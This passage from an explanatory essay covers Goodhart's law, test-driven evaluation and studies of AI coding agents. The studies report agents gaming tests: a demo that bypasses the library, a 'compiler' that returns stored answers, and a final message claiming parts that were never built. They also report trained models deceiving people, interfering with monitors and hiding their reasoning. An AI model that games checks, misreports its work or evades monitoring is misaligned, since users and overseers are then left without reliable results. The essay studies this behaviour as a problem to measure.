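All three effects are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The software examples in the table were added here to illustrate the paper's definitions.

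| Variant | How the measure stops tracking the goal | Example in software |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses the errors in the score | A repair tool keeps a wrong program because the tests miss its fault |
| Extremal | The score moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds | A team that once balanced its work now does nothing but tested work |
| Causal | An action changes the score without changing the quality | A team raises its number of passing tests by adding tests that cannot fail |
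| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A contractor paid for each passing test writes the expected answers into the code |

The first of these is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. Suppose a program's score is its true quality plus random error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. We should then expect a program that scores 4 points above average to be only 2 points above average in quality, with luck accounting for the other 2. Choosing the program with the highest score is still worthwhile, but that program is typically worse than its score suggests.

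The outcome can be much worse if large errors are more common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. For software, this means that if a few of the programs that pass would lose all the bank's records, optimising the measure could be dangerous even if it is nearly right for the rest.

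### When tests are a good enough judge

The argument from diverted effort weakens when tested work also improves untested qualities. Suppose that each hour of tested work improves them as much as half an hour of untested work would, perhaps because simple, clear code is easier both to get right and to secure. The true value becomes 2√*t* + 2√(*u* + *t*/2). Spending all ten hours on tested work now gives the highest possible value, 10.80, so no value is lost by judging the programmer only by the tests.

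The same relationship affects how strongly an employer should reward the measured task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the employer can measure basic teaching exactly and higher-level teaching not at all, the best rate of pay for basic teaching is

α₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more basic teaching, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more higher-level teaching. *C*₁₂ is how much extra effort on one makes the other more tiring, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly higher-level teaching becomes tiring by itself. The best rate of pay for the measured task is lower if the two compete for a teacher's energy (*C*₁₂ is positive) and higher if effort on one makes the other easier (*C*₁₂ is negative).

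Some untested qualities of software improve along with the tested ones, while others don't. Putting all of `transfer` in a database transaction protects it against both crashes and overlapping payments, so a test for one would encourage protection against both. But writing a useful log entry doesn't help make the returned value correct. Shifting effort toward tested qualities should therefore harm logging more than protection against crashes.

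The argument also weakens when the worker cares about the untested work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economists' model to AI agents and use a number λ for how far the evaluation, and not the employer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. In the ten-hour example, an agent with a given λ maximises 2√*t* + (1 − λ) × 2√*u*:

| λ | Hours on tested work | Hours on untested work | True value |
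|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.94 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 8.89 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.49 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 6.92 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 6.32 |

Wang and Huang prove that for any λ above zero, effort on the qualities that nobody evaluates never exceeds the ideal amount and normally falls short of it. They describe this as a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug. The loss may still be small, since an agent with λ = 0.5 achieves 95% of the best value in the table. The proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, which excludes cases where work on tested qualities also improves untested ones.

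Mild pressure to pass tests can help even if the tests are incomplete. Suppose the programmer had been spending one hour on tested work and nine on everything else, for a true value of 8. Moving time to tested work raises the value until it reaches 8.94 at an even split, and moving more time lowers it. The Google Web Server team, whose emergency releases halved after tests became compulsory, was probably still in the range where more attention to tests helps.

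*Consequences of Misaligned AI* also gives conditions under which an incomplete measure keeps helping. If the machine leaves everything outside the measure unchanged, any rise in the score is a real gain. Improvement is certain, up to a point, if the person regularly changes the measure to cover what currently matters most, and the machine wastes nothing and works slowly enough for the person to keep up. But a person can update the measure only after noticing what has got worse, and silent failures are hard to notice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and two other papers for the idea of limiting how hard a system optimises.

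### What this predicts for people and machines

Professional programmers write few versions of a program, and most of those are nearly right, so choosing among them by tests should do little harm. Programmers also usually care about their users and their reputation. Where their work is judged by tests alone, the main danger is that they shift effort toward passing the tests, and this danger should grow with the size of the reward. Employers seem to know this. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers rarely pay workers by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms rely heavily on non-financial ways to guide employees.

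A machine can try thousands of versions with little effort, which makes selection much more important. GenProg is an extreme case, with λ = 1 and almost no information about what good code looks like. A modern AI model has learned from a great deal of human code, so a much larger share of its attempts is correct than of GenProg's, as was true of Prophet. But if its developers also trained it to pass tests, its λ could be high. The theory does not give λ for today's coding agents, so experiments are needed to find out how they behave. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

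Wang and Huang also predict that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. With *T* tools and one extra quality for each pair, there are *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities to check, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. If evaluators write five checks for each tool, they cover 91% of the qualities with ten tools but only about 10% with a hundred. This calculation treats every quality as equally important, but many pairs of tools hardly affect each other, so the real decline would probably be slower.

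More attempts would help to show which effect is at work. If an optimiser draws its attempts at random from the same source, selection alone does not change the share of its passing programs that are correct. If it is learning to game the tests, that share should fall the longer it works. Diverted effort should depend on what is tested, so a new test for logging would improve the logs and might make something else worse. A team needs held-out tests or another source of judgement to see any of this, because the programs pass the optimiser's own tests in every case.

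## What do AI coding agents do when tests decide whether they have succeeded?

Researchers study how far coding agents shift their work towards passing tests by giving the agents a test suite and then judging the results by a separate measure, such as hidden tests or the opinions of the software's maintainers.

### An order for a library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild Microsoft's Fluent UI Table for Angular, a framework for building web pages. The table shows rows of data that users can sort, select and resize, and the original uses React, a rival framework. The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification. The instructions asked for a library of parts that other programmers could use in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out one big demo.

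The researchers had 222 tests that operate a table in a web browser as a user would, for example by clicking a column heading and checking that the rows change order. The original passes all of them. Because a browser can only show a table that is on some page, the tests ran on a demo application. The agents worked under three conditions:

- **No tests:** the agent had to check its work against the original in whatever way it chose.
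- **Tests with a warning:** the agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions told it to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning:** the agent had the same access. The instructions told it to stop once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

The researchers used GitHub's Copilot agent with two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each condition, for a total of 18 runs. In the table, a run counts as bypassing the library if the demo did its own sorting, selection, resizing or keyboard navigation instead of using the library's.

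| Condition | Opus 4.7, tests passed | Runs that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other 11 runs with access, the agent used the tests and scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of those runs, the demo bypassed the library for at least one of the four functions, for a total of 20 cases. In 12 of these cases the library had a complete version that the demo never used, and in the other 8 it had no real version.

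It is as if the bank ordered a payments module for all its branches, and the supplier built a model branch with its own copy of `transfer`. Every test of the model branch would pass even if the module was broken or missing.

In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent delivered only a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library. Its final message still listed reusable table parts, sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had built.

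### Disabling the library to see whether anything breaks

Ma and colleagues looked for bypassed functions by tracing which parts of the library each demo called. To check the result, they replaced the body of a library function with code that does nothing and reran the tests. If the demo relies on the function, some tests should fail.

An Opus 4.7 run and a GPT-5.5 run both scored 222. Disabling the library's resizing function broke 12 of the 29 resizing tests in the Opus 4.7 run but none in the GPT-5.5 run, because the GPT-5.5 demo had its own resizing code. The researchers disabled all 12 of the unused functions, and no test result changed. They also disabled three functions that demos did use, and tests failed each time.

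An automatic check that the demo used the library would probably have exposed most of these cases before delivery. The instructions required the library to be reusable, but none of the 222 tests depended on that.

### What the tests improved and what they displaced

The tests did help with the behaviour they covered. Without them, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours. The agents had checked their work with small tests of their own, which did not operate the table in a browser. One Opus 4.7 run considered a browser test but decided its own tests were enough, and its table failed 33 of the 222. When given the tests, Opus 4.7 kept the library in use in four of six runs and passed everything.

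Even in those four runs, the agent left out work that the tests did not check. All three Opus 4.7 runs without tests included the file that lets other programmers install the library, and 10 or 11 test files written by the agent. None of the six runs with tests had either.

These agents did not run short of time, so the theory of diverted effort, which relies on such a shortage, does not explain this. Opus 4.7 runs lasted 65 to 221 minutes with tests and about 17 to 27 minutes without them. The agent seems to have considered the work finished once the tests passed, so it kept working on whatever they measured and never returned to the rest.

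Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. But the agents' notes suggest that some agents were aiming at the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the software that runs the tests.

### How far 18 runs can go

GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, including the two with the warning. Opus 4.7 did so in two of its three runs without the warning and in none with it. The warning might have worked for Opus, but even if it had no effect, there was a one-in-five chance that both of those runs would be ones without it. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

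The contrast is stronger between runs that used the tests and runs that did not. Agents bypassed the library in 7 of the 11 runs that used the tests and in none of the 7 others, a split that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, however. Agents that did not run the tests delivered no demo that the tests could drive, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of the sorting code. The researchers wrote demos for these runs and made them use the library. They also corrected one of these demos because it supplied behaviour the library lacked, which lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

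The experiment covers one task, one agent program and two models that newer ones have since overtaken. Ma and colleagues say it shows that this behaviour exists but does not show how common it is.

### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures a related gap on more tasks. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see a full description and a set of tests that mostly check one feature each. The researchers withheld other tests that combine the same features as a real user would. A reference program for each task passes both sets, so an agent's program should too if it follows the description.

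For a program that passes a share *s*ᵥ of the visible tests and *s*ₕ of the held-out ones, the researchers define the gap

Δ = *s*ᵥ − *s*ₕ

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gaps varied widely. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size predicted it only loosely.

In the most extreme case, an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised each visible test program and gave a stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It resembles the version of `transfer` that passes four tests by recognising their inputs.

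The agent had earlier written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But it was working inside a search program that tried many versions and favored those with the highest visible scores. Because of this selection effect, the program chose the fake compiler over the real one.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed all the visible tests, which covered selecting, joining and grouping data separately, but only 35% of the held-out tests. Each feature had its own code, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

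Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual name for scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. That label is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an honest but weak programmer would also produce a gap. The gap is better evidence of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality than of what an agent was trying to do.

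Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also fits a lack of skill better than skill at cheating, but no model closed the gap. Giving agents some tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

### More attempts and more supervision

Zhao and colleagues also report an earlier experiment on whether gaming increases as agents work longer. The agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but none in realistic use. After 100 steps, 57.8% did. The increase is consistent with gaming, but the search also kept the best-scoring versions and built on them, so small errors in the measure could have accumulated without any gaming.

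The gap remained under human supervision. *SpecBench* also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with a person directing it. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 C test programs in the established suite its developers had relied on. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

Nearly all of the difference came from programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. As with security, the missing requirement was about what must not happen. The established suite checks that correct programs run correctly but not that incorrect ones fail, so neither the model nor its supervisor had a test that would have revealed the problem.

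### Would the maintainers accept it?

Test results can also be compared with the judgement of experienced programmers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and its automatic grader runs the project's tests on an AI model's solution. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the grader. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

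Maintainers can be too strict, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they did with the automatic grader.

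The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to code that broke other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. A change rejected for style may still work, so the 24 points do not measure wrong code alone. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, which shows that expert review is an unreliable oracle too.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the code, and better instructions might solve many of the problems. The reviewers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and the study used only one benchmark. The reviewers' ratings appeared to improve more slowly over time than the test scores, but METR considers this evidence weak. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025,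 so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

### Why passing tests matters during training

Tests can change the model itself as well as the code it writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the reward often depends on whether the tests pass. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports that developers of leading models increasingly use this method for software and have begun to encounter reward hacking.

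Suppose developers reward every attempt that passes and train the model to produce more attempts like those. The outcome depends on how hard the task is for an honest attempt:

| | Attempts that pass honestly | Attempts that pass by gaming the tests | Gamed share of the rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Very hard task | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

The model games the tests equally often in both cases, but on the very hard task, almost all of its rewarded attempts are gamed. The formula is the same as for selection, *c* / (*c* + *w*), but a mistake now also shapes the model's behaviour on later tasks. Real training is more complicated, and developers look for gamed attempts and try to remove them.

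*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collects evidence of reward hacking. In one experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught OpenAI's o3 model what users wanted and what the grading program rewarded, and made the two conflict. The model favoured the grading program, increasingly so as training went on.

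*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from several companies tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to the summary in *SpecBench*, models took these shortcuts in 13.9% of cases after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% without it. Rogero describes the link as an association. Models trained without reinforcement learning can also learn shortcuts. Rogero cites a program trained with ordinary examples to find pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognise the hospitals where pneumonia was common and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

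### What learning to game tests spread to

According to Rogero's summary of research Anthropic reported in November 2025, models that learned to game their training tasks also became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with systems that monitor them and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

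Anthropic found that the other bad behaviour spreads less if developers tell the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable. Gaming the tests then no longer breaks the model's instructions. Researchers do not fully understand why this remedy works, and it has gaps, so Anthropic recommends combining it with other defences.

Punishing a model for writing about a trick in its reasoning is riskier. Rogero reports that this can teach a model to hide its reasoning while it keeps gaming the tests.

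The problem has also appeared outside experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. At that rate, a company whose programmers start hundreds of sessions a day would have severe cases daily.

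### How often current models cheat

Two recent benchmarks measure how often models cheat when they have the chance. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) uses ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing, games and software. Each task makes it clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a clue that leads to the answer or another unfair advantage. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but using it does. In the software category, an agent has to fix a bug, and it cheats if it looks for the existing fix.

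In December, the security company Gray Swan published its own results from 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the figures in the last column.

| Model | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software only | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 0.8% |
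| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

The two benchmarks use different situations, so a rate from one cannot be compared with a rate from the other. But among the three models tested on both, Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than the other two on each benchmark.

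A model's cheating rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rate on another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in all of the writing tasks. The rate also depends on the agent program that runs the model. Across nine of the categories, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases with Meta's own program and 96.6% with a general one.

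Telling a model not to cheat often reduces cheating, but not reliably. Phan and colleagues found that reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher after a reminder to submit its own work. Models that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step.

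Over 100 independent opportunities, an agent that cheats at a rate of 4.1% has about a 98% chance of cheating at least once, and one that cheats at a rate of 0.8% has about a 55% chance. TechRadar reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

The measured rates may also be too low. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

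### Where newer models have improved

The clearest improvement was from Claude Opus 5 to its successor, Opus 5.5. In the nine CheatBench categories that involve agents, Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases on average and Opus 5.5 in about 11%. Both used Anthropic's own agent program. The drop from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 was much smaller, from 86.4% to about 85%.

Models are not generally becoming more honest, though. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models from the same companies, partly because they found fewer of the clues. Neither older model ever looked for the existing repair in the software tasks, so the zero scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol there are not an improvement on GPT-5. Rogero notes that studies disagree on whether stronger models game tests more. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models, but METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6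 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on one of its sets of software tasks.

Even if agents cheated less, they could still pass tests without building what someone asked for. None of the agents that left the Fluent UI library unused had read hidden answers or tampered with the tests, so a benchmark that counts such acts would probably not have flagged them. Newer models still fall well short on SusVibes and SlopCodeBench, which measure work that ordinary tests leave out.

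## How much of the gap can stronger tests, proofs and production checks close?

A team can write stronger tests, prove that its program follows certain rules for every input, or check those rules while the program serves real users. Each method closes part of the gap, but nearly all such methods check only the guarantees that somebody has stated.

### What coverage and mutation testing measure

Teams often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. The four tests of `transfer` run every line of the function, so its coverage is 100%, as is that of the faulty version that checks for `amount == 0`. Coverage would stay the same if the author deleted every `expect` from the tests, because a line counts once it runs, whether or not a test checks the result.

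*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites earlier research that found only a weak link between a test suite's coverage and its ability to find faults. In some mature suites, the share of code that the tests ran was up to 51 percentage points higher than the share whose results they checked.

Mutation testing measures whether any test would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes one small change to the program, which testers call a mutant, and runs the suite. If a test fails, the suite has killed the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Here are six possible mutants of `transfer`:

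| Change to `transfer` | Result with the four tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the debit | Killed by the normal-transfer test |
| Remove the check for too little money | Killed by the too-little-money test |
| Replace `amount <= 0` with `amount < 0` | Killed by the zero-amount test |
| Replace `amount <= 0` with `amount == 0` | Survives, because no test uses a negative amount |
| Replace `payer.balance < amount` with `payer.balance <= amount` | Survives, because no test pays out a whole balance |
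| Remove `payer is none or` | Survives, because no test has an unknown payer |

The mutation score is 50%, and the surviving mutants show which three tests to add. Those tests would raise the score to 100%, but Ben could still move Anna's money. A mutation tool changes only existing code. `transfer` has no ownership check, transaction or log entry, so the tool cannot remove them and check whether a test fails.

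Once the bank has added these protections, mutation testing becomes useful for them too. If the tool deletes the line that logs refused payments and every test still passes, the team learns that no test checks the log.

### How many faults do real suites miss?

AtCoder is a site that runs programming contests. Contestants submit programs, and hidden official tests decide which ones to accept. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, audited 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems. They had coding agents write new tests after reading only a problem's description and one human solution. When a program failed one of these tests, the researchers checked that the program was really at fault:

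1. The answers of eight accepted human solutions served as the oracle.
2. Where the right answer was in dispute, brute-force programs, which are slow but simple, settled it.
3. A separate program confirmed that the input obeyed the rules of the problem.

One agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, found 589 faulty programs across 74 of the 106 problems, or 2.9% of the programs audited. Five agents together found at least 906, or 4.4%.

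Codex's tests first seemed to show that 729 programs were faulty. When the researchers checked these results, they cleared 125 of the programs because a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with them and not with the eight reference solutions. Another 15 programs differed from the expected answer only by rounding.

The official suites remained slightly better on programs that AtCoder had originally rejected, catching 93.6% of them, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' suites. The comparison favours the official suites, since it uses only programs that they had rejected. Still, Codex's tests missed 1,136 faulty programs that the official tests caught, so it would make sense to use both.

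This method is easy to apply to contests because the rules are precise, each program returns one answer, and hundreds of people have solved the same problem independently. It is harder to apply to software such as a bank's payment service, because no bank has eight separately written versions to compare.

An agent testing new software may have only a description to work from. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed descriptions of 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. The benchmark also includes an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, each breaking a single requirement. Claude Opus 5's suites caught the most faults, 55.5%. GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and the other four models' suites each caught less than 40%.

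The agents had understood the descriptions. Of the tests that Opus 5 wrote, 96.1% passed on the correct application, and when it built the applications itself, its versions passed 91.8% of the original tests. But it wrote too few tests that could distinguish a correct program from a nearly correct one. For example, one application had to accept several files at once, and a faulty version ignored the second file. Opus 5 tested with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one and missed it.

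The original suites catch all of these faults because the researchers kept only the faults that those suites catch. The benchmark therefore does not show how well a human tester would do with the same descriptions.

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for single requirements. Their best agent wrote a test that passed on the correct program for 82.8% of 5,086 requirements. Only 33.8% of its tests passed and also caught every fault that the developers' own test caught. Most of the weak tests fell short where the requirement left the starting conditions or the expected result unclear.

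Banik and colleagues examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files in real projects. They found that 80.2% contained no check or only a weak one, such as whether a result exists. That figure overstates the problem, because a changed file may already have contained good checks. Among newly created test files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, and the study does not compare the agents with human programmers.

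### Testing with fewer assumptions

A developer who writes an example-based test assumes that the chosen input is likely to expose bugs, that the expected answer is right, and that the program will run in production much as it does in the test. Property-based, metamorphic and simulation testing each relax one of these assumptions.

**Property-based testing** removes the need to choose inputs by hand. The tester states a rule, and a tool tries it on many generated inputs:

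```
for each of 1,000 random amounts, some of them negative:
    set up anna with 100 and ben with 20
    transfer("anna", "ben", amount)
    expect balance("anna") + balance("ben") == 120
    expect balance("ben") >= 20
```

The `amount == 0` bug allows a transfer of −50, which leaves Anna with 150 and Ben with −30. This breaks the second rule, that the payee never loses money, but not the first, the bank's invariant, because the balances still add up to 120. Random inputs help only if one of the rules forbids the faulty behaviour.

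A rule can also be useless if it takes its expected value from the code it tests. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured 12 property-based suites for an air traffic control simulator with 366 mutants. The suites killed only three mutants that the handwritten tests had missed. One rule required the racetrack-shaped pattern that a waiting aircraft flies to be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius. A mutant made the radius 24% too small, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty function. When Canedo took the expected width from published flight procedures instead, the suite killed 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program.

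That is one system with tests written by one person, but Canedo also summarises a comparison by Ravi and Coblenz across 40 Python projects. Together, ordinary and property-based tests caught 1,610 mutants. Ordinary tests caught 1,365 of them, and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that ordinary tests missed. Property-based tests were about 50 times as effective per test.

**Metamorphic testing** lets a tester check a program without knowing the right answer, by comparing two runs whose results must be related in a known way. For example, a tester can check that the sine of 1.234 equals the sine of π − 1.234 without knowing either value. For `transfer`, paying 10 and then 20 should leave the same balances as paying 30 at once. The test for the leak in `can_receive` works this way too. A metamorphic test misses any fault that affects both runs equally. If Anna pays into a yen account,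 for instance, two small payments and one large one are wrong by the same factor.

**Simulation testing** checks a program under unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. The program runs against a simulated clock, network and disk, and the simulator decides which step happens next and when something fails. If a run goes wrong, a tester can replay the same sequence of events.

Two overlapping payments from Anna's account can run in six orders, four of which lose an update. If the simulator picks an order at random for each run, the chance that ten runs all miss the fault is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. With real timing, the payments collided only about once in 500 tries. A simulator that paused DynamoDB's Enactors at random moments might have produced the October 2025 race, even if no tester had thought of that order.

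Programmers have to write the software so that all its information about time, disks and other machines comes through the simulator, which is hard to do in an old program. The simulator produces only the failures its makers thought of, and someone must still state the invariant each run has to satisfy.

### Proving a rule for every input

Even a thousand random amounts are a sample. A formal proof covers all amounts, because it is an argument about the code and not a set of runs. Suppose *B* stands for the balances before a transfer of amount *a*, and *B*′ for the balances afterwards. A formal specification of `transfer` could be:

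- If the function returns "ok", then *a* > 0, *a* ≤ *B*(from), *B*′(from) = *B*(from) − *a*, *B*′(to) = *B*(to) + *a*, and no other balance changes.
- If the function returns anything else, no balance changes.

The proof follows the code. The function reaches the debit only after passing all three checks, so at that point *a* > 0 and *a* ≤ *B*(from). The debit then subtracts *a* from one balance, and the credit adds it to the other. The proof fails for the version with `amount == 0`, because *a* ≠ 0 does not imply *a* > 0.

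The proof of the original version also fails, in a case that no test covers. If Anna pays 30 to herself, her balance stays at 100, but the specification requires it to be both 70 and 130. The code is harmless here, but the specification is wrong, so the author has to decide what should happen and add the condition that the two accounts differ.

In practice a person or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step.

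Even after the correction, the proved `transfer` lets Ben move Anna's money, takes two seconds with a million accounts and writes nothing to a log. The specification has no requirements for who may call `transfer`, how long it takes or what it logs. The specification also compares only the balances before and after one complete run, so it does not cover a crash halfway through or two payments running at once.

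### What formal specifications revealed about SWE-bench

METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions to some of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which grades solutions with hidden tests. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500, and 85.0% of its solutions passed. AI auditors then wrote new tests, looking for inputs on which a passing solution behaved differently from the human repair. A new test counted only if the human repair passed it and the AI's solution failed. After this audit, 58.2% still passed.

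The auditors overturned 134 of the 425 passing solutions, or about 32%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in the pass rate across all 500 tasks, in percentage points. Some of the overturned solutions may be acceptable, because the auditors took the human repair as the standard of correct behaviour even where the original problem report does not specify the behaviour.

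Earlier audits had also found wrong solutions that passed the tests. Amrollahi and colleagues cite SWE-Bench+, which classed 55.36% of the solutions it examined as suspicious, and UTBoost, which found 92 wrong solutions and estimated that published scores were 6 to 7 points too high. These estimates vary so much partly because the audits used different models and definitions of a wrong solution.

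The *SWE-PROOF* researchers also gave every task a formal specification, a correct program and a machine-checked proof. They summarised existing functions that the repair did not touch as assumptions, and tested those assumptions on many inputs. Each specification had to reject the original buggy code and small mutants of the correct code. This let them measure how much a specification helps an agent:

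| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem report | 85.0% |
| The report, with an instruction to write its own specification and prove its code against it | 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the proof tool |
| The report and the places in the code to change | 88.2% |
| The report and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2%, depending on the proof tool |

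The correct specifications came from an AI agent that had seen the human repair and the hidden tests. The researchers screened out hints about how to write the repair, but the specifications still answered questions that the problem reports left open. The gain therefore shows the value of knowing exactly what people want, and a programmer starting a new feature usually doesn't know that.

With a careful description in structured English, an even higher share of tasks, 97.8%, passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also passed the audit. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% passed the tests and had a proof. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers judged the results, since any departure from the human repair could count against a task in the audit, while a proof covers only what is in the specification.

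Agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications because these were often incomplete. Only 56% passed a check by AI auditors. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was describing some of the affected functions correctly and leaving out the rest. An agent that forgets a requirement when it writes tests will probably forget it in the specification too.

### The Stanford experiment and newer proofs

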